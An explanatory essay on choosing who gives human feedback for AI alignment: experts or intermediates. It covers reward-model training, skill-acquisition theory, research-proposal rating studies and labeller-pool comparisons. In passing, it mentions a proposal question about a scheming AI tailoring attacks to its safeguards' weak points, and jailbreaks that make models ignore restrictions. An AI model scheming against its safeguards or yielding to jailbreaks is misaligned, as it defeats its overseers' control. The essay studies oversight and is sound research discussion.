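# Who should give feedback for AI alignment: top experts or deliberate intermediates?

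## Labels, rationales, critiques and levels of skill

Human feedback consists of people's judgments of what an AI system produces. Developers use it to train the system toward the behaviour they want and to test whether the training worked. It is one of the main tools of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Anyone setting up a feedback project has to decide whom to ask. Leading experts may judge quickly and well but struggle to explain their judgments, while students or junior professionals may explain every step but get more cases wrong.

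*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians type in a medical question, read answers from two randomly chosen AI models and pick the one they prefer. One question was what the diagnostic workup should include next for an otherwise healthy 50-year-old with a first seizure and normal laboratory tests. Imagine two answers. Answer A recommends a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and advises waiting for the results before starting medication. Answer B recommends starting an anti-seizure drug today and booking the recording, but doesn't mention a scan.

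A senior physician reads both and clicks A within fifteen seconds. A final-year medical student takes ten minutes and also picks A. The student writes that a first seizure at fifty can come from a tumour or an old stroke, that a scan could reveal either, and that B leaves the scan out. The student also marks A down for omitting a lumbar puncture, which a patient with no fever and no other sign of infection does not normally need.

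The physician gave only a *label*, a verdict on an output, in this case that A is better than B. The student gave the same label and a *rationale*, the reasons for it. The rationale contains two *critiques*, statements of what is wrong with an output and where. The critique about the missing scan is correct, but the one about the lumbar puncture is a mistake that no one would have seen if the student had given only a label.

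Projects differ a lot in how much written reasoning they collect. On MedArena the box for reasons was optional, and clinicians filled it in for 153 of 1,571 preferences, or 9.7%. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, often in phrases like "breaks down the causes better". Around a fifth concerned accuracy, and these were more specific. One clinician wrote that the losing model had invented a balloon-shaped structure in a tissue image that actually showed a classic sign of Alzheimer's disease. The low rate does not prove that clinicians cannot explain their choices, since they did not have to try. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, required a justification of 10 to 50 words with every label.

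### How a label trains a model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good medical answer, but people can usually tell a better answer from a worse one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a core reason for collecting comparisons, which is that judging answers is far easier than writing a good one from scratch. A comparison only ranks the answers shown, so even when both are wrong, the label still carries information about which is less wrong.

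To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, developers train a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs. The standard recipe uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge picking A equals A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score *r* gives

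$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Lambert derives the following version of the fitting in *Lecture 2* of the course accompanying the book. Developers take a language model and add a final layer that turns a question and its answer into one number, which is meaningless at first. For each labelled pair, the training program computes both scores and puts the difference into the formula to get the probability of the labeller's choice. The penalty for that pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so a surprising label changes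 the model more than an expected one. The program then adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and moves on to more pairs. Developers usually go through the data only once, to avoid fitting its quirks. Afterwards the reward model can score answers that no human has seen, and developers train the main model to earn high scores without changing too much from its original version.

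The basic formula has no term for who gave the label. Suppose ten people compare the two seizure answers and seven choose A. The score difference that best fits those ten labels is the logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85, and it is the same whether the seven are professors or students. (A developer can of course weight some people's labels more heavily, but then the developer has to know whose deserve it.)

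Strength of preference is mostly lost too. Labellers often rate how much better one response is than another, from "slightly better" to "much better", but developers commonly reduce the rating to a winner and a loser. Meta added a margin to the training formula for its language model Llama 2 to preserve the strength of preference, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

The label also doesn't record the reason for the choice. Our physician may have clicked A because of the scan or because A was better laid out, and the label would be the same. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert complains that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number, along with any bias from how the comparison was framed. He calls the Bradley-Terry formula a useful approximation and not a law of nature, which seems fair. It has lasted because it works tolerably well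 with data that is cheap to collect.

Rationales and critiques have to enter training in other ways. A project manager can read rationales to check whether labellers followed the instructions, or to catch verdicts based on false beliefs. Recurring reasons can go into a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that people or models use to score outputs. Developers can also train a model to write its reasons before giving a verdict. A person or a model can use a critique to repair the answer, in this case by adding the scan to B, and the repaired answer becomes new training material. Developers can also train models to write critiques themselves, an approach that *LLM Wardens* (2026) mentions for computer code.

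Written feedback conveys more than a click, but Lambert says it is harder to collect and developers seldom use it extensively. A middle course is to label each step of the reasoning, which in mathematics can work better than labelling only the final result, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). But much of medicine is open-ended, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that open-ended work often lacks steps with a verifiable answer of their own.

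### When the work is hard to check

A physician can easily compare the seizure answers, but judging a two-hundred-page treatment protocol or a proof that no human has read is much harder. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge reliably unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions of the underlying problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described it as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. A project that hires top experts faces both the shortage of time in the first definition and the shortage of ability in the second.

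The point at which people need help depends on whom the project has hired, since an answer that is beyond the student may be well within the physician's reach. The help also changes what people have to judge. In debate, one of the best-known proposals, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human picks the winner. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that the human then assesses the arguments and not the underlying task. Other proposals break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can handle. The definitions don't settle whether someone who is superb at recognising the right answer is also superb at following a long argument about it. For now, most of the evidence will have to come from experiments, because as of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI lab using such protocols in production.

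### The Dreyfus model of skill

The applied mathematician Stuart Dreyfus and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, both at Berkeley, gave the best-known account of why we might expect the physician to be fast and silent and the student slow and talkative. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), a report for the US Air Force, they argued that people begin with abstract rules and come to rely more and more on concrete cases. This reversed the common view that learners progress from the concrete to the abstract.

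They revised the stages in a 1986 book. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) summarises the revised version. The names shifted between stages from one version to the next, and the table matches them only roughly.

| Stage in 1986 | What the person goes by | How the person decides what to do | Closest stage in 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Features that anyone can recognise, such as a speedometer reading | Applies rules | Novice |
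| Advanced beginner | Also patterns learned from examples, such as the sound of a straining engine | Applies rules and maxims | Competence |
| Competence | A plan, deliberately chosen, that settles what matters | Reasons it out | Between competence and proficiency |
| Proficiency | An immediate sense of what matters | Reasons it out | Proficiency |
| Expertise | The same immediate sense, with finer distinctions | Responds at once | Expertise |

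The 1980 version had a further stage, mastery, in which the expert stops monitoring the performance and becomes absorbed in it. The 1986 list dropped this stage. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) brought mastery back as a sixth stage but redefined it as a drive to go beyond what normally works. The meaning of "competent" in this literature therefore depends on the year of the version being used.

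Drivers leaving a motorway on a wet day illustrate the later stages of skill. The competent driver considers the speed, the road surface and the time available, concludes that the car is going too fast, and then works out whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. The proficient driver feels that the car is going too fast but still has to decide what to do. The expert feels it and responds without deliberating.

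The Dreyfuses attribute the change to experience. Someone who remembers few cases needs a rule or a plan to decide what to do. After thousands of cases, the learner has sorted situations into increasingly specific types, each linked to a response, and no longer needs to reason from one to the other. Dreyfus notes that excellent chess players can play at five to ten seconds a move without serious loss of quality, and cites an estimate that they distinguish about 100,000 types of position.

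In a feedback project, a competent labeller has just worked through a chain of reasons and can write it down, but an expert may have no such chain to report. Rousse and Dreyfus accept that experts often cannot explain how or why they acted as they did. They mention experienced cooks who have never taught and find it hard to break a familiar dish into steps. Research on medical expertise describes a related "intermediate effect", in which people of middling skill recall or explain more of a case than either novices or experts.

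The evidence for all this is thinner than its fame suggests. The 1980 report included no experiment of its own and drew on performers' descriptions of learning, including an ethnographer's account of learning jazz piano, along with pilot interviews and flight manuals. The Dreyfus brothers defended this choice by arguing that laboratories distort skilled behaviour. They cited research on judges who followed the published guidelines when they knew they were in a study, but leaned heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers in real courtrooms. The example is a good one, but people's accounts of their own skill might be as misleading as their behaviour in a laboratory. The Dreyfuses did later have an international chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers read out at about one per second while playing five-second chess against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than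 held his own over a series of games. However, he was only one player, and chess gives far clearer feedback than medicine does.

The claim that experts don't deliberate is also conditional, though critics have often read it as absolute. Rousse and Dreyfus say it applies when things are proceeding normally, and that an expert in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation falls back on step-by-step calculation. AI output may well be unfamiliar in this sense. A physician's intuition comes largely from seeing patients, which may not prepare them to spot one invented fact in a fluent paragraph. So a physician can be an expert in the clinic but closer to competent when labelling AI output.

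### What "expert" means in annotation studies

Here an *expert* is someone whose results show that their judgement in a field is among the best available. An *intermediate* has training in the field but still works through cases step by step, and a *novice* has little or no training. People who build datasets usually use "expert" more loosely.

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, separates experts from ordinary crowdworkers, and later papers rely on that split. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, calls the first group screened domain experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the criterion as a graduate degree in the relevant domain. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) says the project determined expertise by asking whether people held a bachelor's or graduate degree. Both a recent graduate and a leading specialist could meet any of these descriptions.

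Elsewhere the bar sits in different places:

- Wang and colleagues asked their specialists for a relevant degree in science subjects, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages.
- Wu and colleagues checked professional credentials for US clinicians but could not verify those from other countries. Of their users, 62% had at least five years of licensed experience.
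- *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) used professional copy-editors and writers with 15 to 30 years of experience.

All of these are credentials or years served, which don't measure how often the person is right. A study that reports "experts against crowdworkers" may have compared intermediates with novices, and would then reveal very little about top experts.

Better reporting would help, since published papers describe their annotators unevenly. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers gave at least some information about annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but about their training for only 18.7%. When team members read a sample of papers by hand, annotator expertise was among the items they agreed on least, because the descriptions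 were often incomplete or ambiguous. Jha complains that the field treats annotators' identity as an implementation detail.

For a given field and budget, the choice between experts in the strict sense and intermediates has to be made separately for each kind of feedback, because each kind has a different standard of success. A label only has to be right. A rationale has to give reasons that are sound, that actually led to the verdict, and that someone else can apply to the next case. A critique has to identify a real fault precisely enough for another person to find it, though a critic who does this well may still miss the most important fault.

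## Testing whether the field has real experts

A project manager who pays a senior physician for fifteen-second verdicts assumes that those verdicts are usually right. Before comparing experts with intermediates, the manager has to find out whether anyone in the field can make quick judgements that deserve trust.

### When intuition works

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists with opposite attitudes to intuition, took up this question together. Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of intuition, including his own. As a young man in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. He remained just as sure after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments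 had almost no predictive value.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that Kahneman and Klein agreed on most of what mattered, though they had expected to disagree. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation brings back a memory that provides the answer. This works only if the situation contains cues that reliably indicate what is happening or about to happen. The person also needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

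Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot a baby developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive. Sick babies show early signs, and the nurse soon learns whether the hunch was right. Stock-picking lacks regular cues, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasting seems to lack them too. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who forecast distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Cues can be regular without making the outcome certain, so a poker player can have real skill and still lose plenty of hands.

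Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. One early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease himself. Similarly, if managers grade labellers by how often they match a senior reviewer, the labellers will learn the reviewer's habits, including the reviewer's mistakes.

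Neither condition depends on how sure a person feels. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on the consistency of the information rather than its quality, so weak but repetitive evidence can produce strong conviction. This is worrying for anyone judging AI output, since a fluent answer can restate one unsupported claim in several ways.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had reached a compatible view by comparing professions. Researchers had drawn conflicting conclusions about experts, he argued, largely because they had studied different fields. Those who studied decisions looked mostly at work concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking looked at static subjects such as physics. His review sorted occupations as follows:

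- Experienced people did well as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts.
- They did poorly as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.
- Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

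A profession's prestige doesn't show whether its members have real expertise, since livestock judges did well and court judges did not. The list is more than thirty years old, and a profession may well improve once it starts tracking its outcomes. But the general idea has lasted. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

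The professions on both lists may be the most instructive. An auditor can be expert on hard data such as unpaid invoices but much weaker on signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule. A project manager therefore has to ask about expertise in particular tasks rather than in a whole profession.

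### Code, diagnosis, morals and alignment

A code reviewer who predicts that a change will break a program can run the tests and find out within minutes. Reviewers who do this for years should develop sound hunches about ordinary bugs. Their hunches about whether a design will be hard to maintain in three years are less trustworthy, because they may have moved to another team before they can see the result. Sound hunches about security are even harder to develop, because a reviewer who misses a flaw that nobody exploits hears nothing, just like one who approves safe code.

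Kahneman and Klein regard medicine as a field with fairly regular cues, but the feedback varies widely. A scan will soon show whether the 50-year-old with a first seizure has a tumour, while an emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never hear what happened next. Mental health looks worse, since recovery from depression takes months and depends on much besides the advice. Both psychiatrists and clinical psychologists were on Shanteau's list of poor performers. So a project that collects ratings of AI advice about depression can't assume that its clinicians' quick verdicts are as good as a neurologist's on seizures.

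Moral judgement fails the test in a more basic way. Suppose a doctor lies to a dying patient to spare her distress. No later event will reveal whether the lie was wrong. The doctor can learn whether colleagues approve, but years of such feedback would train someone to predict approval, which is a different skill. Moral expertise could still exist, because the two conditions apply to intuition, and a moral philosopher's skill may lie in slow work such as noticing a contradiction or a consideration everyone else has missed. Ordinary expertise also helps with the factual parts of many moral disputes. But a project that hires ethicists should probably pay for their arguments rather than their quick ratings.

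Alignment researchers soon learn whether an experiment was feasible in four months, but they get no prompt feedback on whether a safety method that works on today's models will still work on much more capable ones, which is often what they most need to judge. The models also change so fast that a regularity someone learned two years ago may no longer hold. This suggests that their quick judgements will be fairly weak, and there is now some direct evidence on this question.

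### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 short research proposals. They wanted to build a test of whether AI models can recognise good safety research, and first had to find out whether people can. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that a scheming AI system might tailor to the weak points of the safeguards around it.

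The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Nobody becomes an expert in the strict sense in six months, so the group was probably a mix of experts and intermediates.

Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, with 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence in each set of scores. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements for an hour per five questions, and then everyone could revise their scores.

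Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the preference implied by one researcher's scores with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Comparing across pairs was sensible because two people who have just discussed something tend to agree whether or not they have learned anything. Random choices would agree about half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
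|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Working alone, the researchers did barely better than chance. Discussion did not improve their overall results, and agreement across all confidence levels fell from 53% to 49%. Only judgements that people held with strong confidence after discussion were clearly better than chance.

Strong confidence was not very informative before the discussion, which fits the warning that confidence is a poor guide. It became informative only after a colleague had had a chance to attack the judgement, perhaps because people who discovered that they had misread a proposal became less sure. Baig and colleagues also checked whether discussion did more than average the two opinions. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so talking does appear to have added something.

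The evidence for this is thin, though. The 68% figure comes from about 60 comparisons, so the margin of error would be around 12 percentage points either way even if they were all independent, which they weren't. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 strongly confident preferences after discussion, and that person's agreement with outsiders was 62%, up from 59% for all their solo preferences. Six others supplied between two and eight each, and three supplied none. A project could reasonably copy the procedure, but should not count on gaining 15 points.

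Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The most common cause, at 23%, was different empirical expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text caused 6%, and uncertainty about how fully a proposal had to answer its question caused 5%. The rest were miscellaneous.

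More time and reading could fix the misreadings and the gaps in knowledge. The different expectations are harder to fix, and are unsurprising in a field where people seldom see how their predictions turn out. Differences in values may not need fixing. In one conversation, a researcher favoured a simple check on whether *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, leave detectable traces. The partner found the idea unoriginal. They understood each other well, but both kept their rankings.

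For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. Without that limit, a single proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. These rules left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues put human performance on these pairs at 77%. For each proposal, they randomly picked one of the scores given by the two researchers outside the original discussion, then checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score. They could do this for 85 pairs. A more common method counts only pairs in which the same outside researcher scored both proposals. They note in their summary that this method gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

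The 77% figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because someone found them easy to judge, so it isn't the rate at which safety researchers agree about research proposals in general. The 53% figure is more relevant to an ordinary reviewer working alone on an ordinary stack of proposals.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so nobody knows which proposals were actually better. To see how far agreement can stand in for accuracy, suppose two people choose between two options, each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

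$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 68% corresponds to either *p* = 0.8 or *p* = 0.2, because two people who are each wrong 80% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 80% of the time.

The assumption that experts judge independently is also generous. People in a small field read the same papers and often train in the same programmes, so they may make the same mistakes. These *shared errors* raise agreement without raising accuracy. The problem affects any test that uses expert opinion as its standard, including HealthBench, which scores AI models' medical answers against rubrics written by physicians.

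In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also slipped two AI-written proposals into the first selection round for an Anthropic research fellowship, among proposals by professional researchers. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and none of the selectors noticed that an AI had written them. In a separate comparison, reviewers preferred AI-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time. Baig and colleagues attribute this mostly to noise, because the reviewers also agreed with one another only about half the time. That seems right, but it means these reviewers' preferences could not have revealed any difference in quality.

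### Judging arguments without an answer key

Moral philosophy and much of alignment theory will never have an answer key. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) try to work around this by having people judge arguments instead of conclusions. Two philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that a particular objection to it is good.

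Their dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions in ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, AI safety, politics and other subjects. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 overall and on specific criteria, including how central its target is, how well the attack succeeds, and how correct and clear the critique is. Rating a short item takes 5 to 15 minutes. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other people each rated fewer.

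One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but mistaken, because the first premise only states a fact about what someone believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which counts her beliefs about what people ought to do as true. The AI model Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9 overall, while three human raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. The same raters gave between 0.95 and 1 to a critique that identified the problem in the second premise.

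That is a real skill, and anyone can check it by following the reasoning. It also took care, because a labeller who went by first impressions might well have sided with the model.

Cooper and colleagues tested how far their raters agreed by having four people rate the same 52 critiques and two others rate some of them. The raters worked without seeing one another's scores, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, where they were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Before these discussions, the raters' average distance from the final group average was between 0.081 and 0.127 on a weighted measure where 0 means identical scores. Afterwards it was between 0.058 and 0.069. For GPT-5, the best AI model at the time, the average distance was 0.169.

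Much of the improvement may have come from raters rechecking their own work. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and her distance fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult AI judgements but felt that they added little. These figures make the process look somewhat better than it was, because distance is measured from the average the raters reached after talking to each other, which includes their own final scores.

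The raters disagreed more often about what a text meant than about morals. For example, one position was that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique of this position relied on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find that view intuitive, but philosophers know serious objections to it. Raters had to decide whether to score the critique as it first appears or count those objections against it. They tried to balance the two, but not always in the same way. Clearer instructions would help with this kind of disagreement, but more expertise might not.

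Only three large disagreements remained, and raters with opposite views on a conclusion could still agree on how strong a critique was. Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments greatly reduces subjectivity but can't remove it. This is fair for their own group, but most of the raters also built the dataset, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Their study supports slow, well-discussed judgements of arguments, but it gives no reason to trust an ethicist's quick verdict on a conclusion.

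### A pilot test

A project can test its own candidates before it commits most of its budget. For example, five senior specialists and five advanced students could each work alone through 100 pairs of AI answers. The project would already know which answer is right in 40 of the pairs. Another 40 would be ordinary pairs from the planned work, and the remaining 20 would be hidden repeats that the person had labelled about a week earlier. These numbers are only illustrative.

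Asking colleagues to name the best people in the field is a reasonable way to find the senior candidates. Kahneman and Klein say that researchers who study expertise in natural settings usually do this, because few professions have scores like those in chess. The trial then shows whether the colleagues were right.

The hidden repeats measure how consistent each person is. Inconsistency can reduce accuracy more than one might expect. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a simple formula to predict that clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula was based only on the clinician's habits, but it applied them the same way every time.

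Repeated pairs also help to interpret disagreement between people. Suppose a labeller gives their usual answer 90% of the time. Their answers to repeated pairs will match 82% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two colleagues with identical views and the same inconsistency would also agree only 82% of the time. So if people match themselves on 70% of repeats and each other on 68% of pairs, inconsistency can explain nearly all of their disagreement. TASTE's percentages compare researchers with one another, so they don't show how much of the disagreement came from inconsistency.

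The repeats should show the two answers in reverse order. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals shifted one AI model's stated preferences by 25 percentage points on average. People may be less affected by order, but checking takes no extra work.

Items with known outcomes are the most valuable part of the trial and the hardest to find. For code, a project can use old changes that later caused a failure, paired with ones that didn't. For diagnosis, it can use past cases that a biopsy or a long follow-up settled. For alignment, it can describe two methods that someone has already compared and ask candidates which worked better. The candidates must not have seen the results, or the trial will test their memory. In ethics, the best available substitute is an argument with a planted logical or factual error, which tests reasoning but not values.

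Forty such items are enough to identify most people who are guessing, but not to rank good candidates. Someone who is right 75% of the time in the long run could easily score from 62% to 88%. Telling apart two people whose accuracy differs by five points would take many hundreds of items. Items with known answers may also be easier than the real work, because cases with clear outcomes tend to be more clear-cut.

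When very few items have known answers, the pattern of people's answers may help show who knows most. Lee et al. (2012) used a cognitive model to estimate people's expertise in tasks such as putting American holidays in order, and compared those estimates with the accuracy of the answers. Ordering holidays is very different from judging safety research, so a project should treat such estimates as a supplement.

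Candidates should also state their confidence each time. The project can then check whether their confidence predicts their accuracy, both before and after they discuss in pairs. Any comparison after the discussion should be with people outside the pair, as in TASTE.

| What the trial shows | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| People often contradict themselves on repeats | Haste, vague instructions or a task without regular cues | Allow more time, clarify the question and run the trial again |
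| Each person is consistent but they disagree with each other | Different expectations or values | Ask for reasons, and separate factual questions from value questions |
| People agree but do no better than chance on known items | Shared errors, possibly from misleading feedback | Don't buy quick labels from this group |
| Specialists and students do equally well on known items | Seniority adds little on this task, or the trial is too small to show it | Choose on cost and on how well people explain |
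| Specialists are consistent and clearly more accurate | Real expertise on this kind of item | Use their quick labels |
| No known items exist, but people are consistent and agree | A stable shared opinion, which may be wrong | Record it as opinion and rely more on arguments |

Experts are often skilled at some tasks in their field but not others, so the project should work through this table separately for each kind of item. The same physicians might pass the test for seizures and fail it for depression. In that case, it would make sense to buy their quick labels for the seizure answers and ask for their reasons on the rest.

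## Comparing experts and non-experts as labellers

A project can learn about its own candidates by running a pilot. Other researchers have already asked groups with different levels of skill to judge the same items, and their results give some idea of what to expect from a pilot.

The comparison closest to ordinary feedback work uses MultiPref, the public dataset whose "experts" qualified by holding a degree. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of AI answers, with ties allowed. Jha used these labels to measure the effect of the *annotator pool*, the people a project hires to label its data.

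The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, and a pool of two has no majority when its members disagree. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The two pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of them and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

Some of these reversals would occur even if both pools were equally good and wanted the same things. Suppose everyone picks the better answer 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Two people will both be right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%. On pairs where each pool is unanimous, the two pools will pick opposite winners about 11% of the time by chance. So the 9.2% figure doesn't show that degree-holders judge differently from the crowd. Jha also found a reversal rate of 8.5% on 246 comparisons from another test, MT-Bench, where the two groups were the people who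 created the test and the experts they had recruited.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares highly educated in-house annotators, who had gone through several rounds of training, with annotators from the general public. On 209 pairs of answers, the two groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time and opposite verdicts 4.5% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one group called a tie.

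### Why a stable ranking proves little

Jha also ranked six AI models using each pool's labels, and the two rankings were identical. This is limited reassurance, because with only six models, win rates can shift noticeably without changing the order. Switching pools changed the models' win rates by between -2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The closest two models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position in 28% of the samples.

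With ten models spread over the same range, the chance of at least one change rises to 86%, and with twenty, a change is nearly certain. These estimates assume that the shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with six models.

A stable ranking is even weaker evidence about reward models. A ranking averages over thousands of comparisons, so the crowd's errors in favour of one chatbot can cancel out its errors in favour of another. A reward model learns from each comparison, including the text of both answers. Suppose crowdworkers like long answers more than experts do, and two chatbots write long answers equally often. The crowd's preference won't help either chatbot in the ranking. But a reward model trained on the crowd's labels will learn to score long answers higher, and the main model will then learn to write them.

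Random disagreements do less harm, because they mostly shrink the differences between scores. Readers can't tell from a ranking which kind of disagreement affected it. Jha expects the choice of pool to affect reward models but did not train any.

Jha tested three AI judges, and all of them agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because their developers trained them largely on crowd labels, but Jha had no way to check. The order of the answers mattered more than whether the judges were compared with the crowd or the experts, since swapping the answers reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs. Still, a developer who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" should say whether those humans were experts or crowd workers.

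None of this makes the experts right and the crowd wrong, especially since many of MultiPref's "experts" are probably intermediates.

### Headlines, translations and calculus

The classic case for cheap labels comes from Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to do five language tasks that experts had already done. In one task, people rated 100 news headlines for anger, fear and other emotions. A single expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts, against 0.43 for a single non-expert. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

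Averaging ratings from four non-experts was enough to match one expert overall. Two were enough for anger, but surprise took nine, and even ten were too few for fear. The 7,000 ratings cost two dollars in total.

The experts also made mistakes. In another task, workers decided what kind of president each passage was about. Their majority verdict differed from the expert answer in only one of 177 passages, which was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The expert answer wrongly labelled him as the head of a company.

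Snow and colleagues then trained simple programs to predict the emotions in a headline from its words. Programs trained on one set of non-expert ratings did better than programs trained on one expert's ratings on five of seven scales. They suggest that a program trained on one expert's ratings picks up that expert's rating habits, while a set of non-expert ratings comes from several people whose habits partly cancel out. That is plausible, but the average correlations with the experts' ratings were only 0.12 for the expert-trained programs and 0.14 for the others, so neither kind predicted the ratings well. These tasks also gave experts little chance to do better than non-experts, since most people who read English can tell a sad headline from a happy one.

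Translation requires more skill. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, asked crowdworkers and professional translators to rate the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. Some were by people and others by leading machine translation systems of 2020. These are some of the average scores for English to German:

| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
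|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine system | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine system | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The professionals ranked all three human versions above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked two machine systems above the paraphrase, which linguists made by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. The crowd's scores also fell within a much narrower range. For Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while the professionals ranked both human translations highest.

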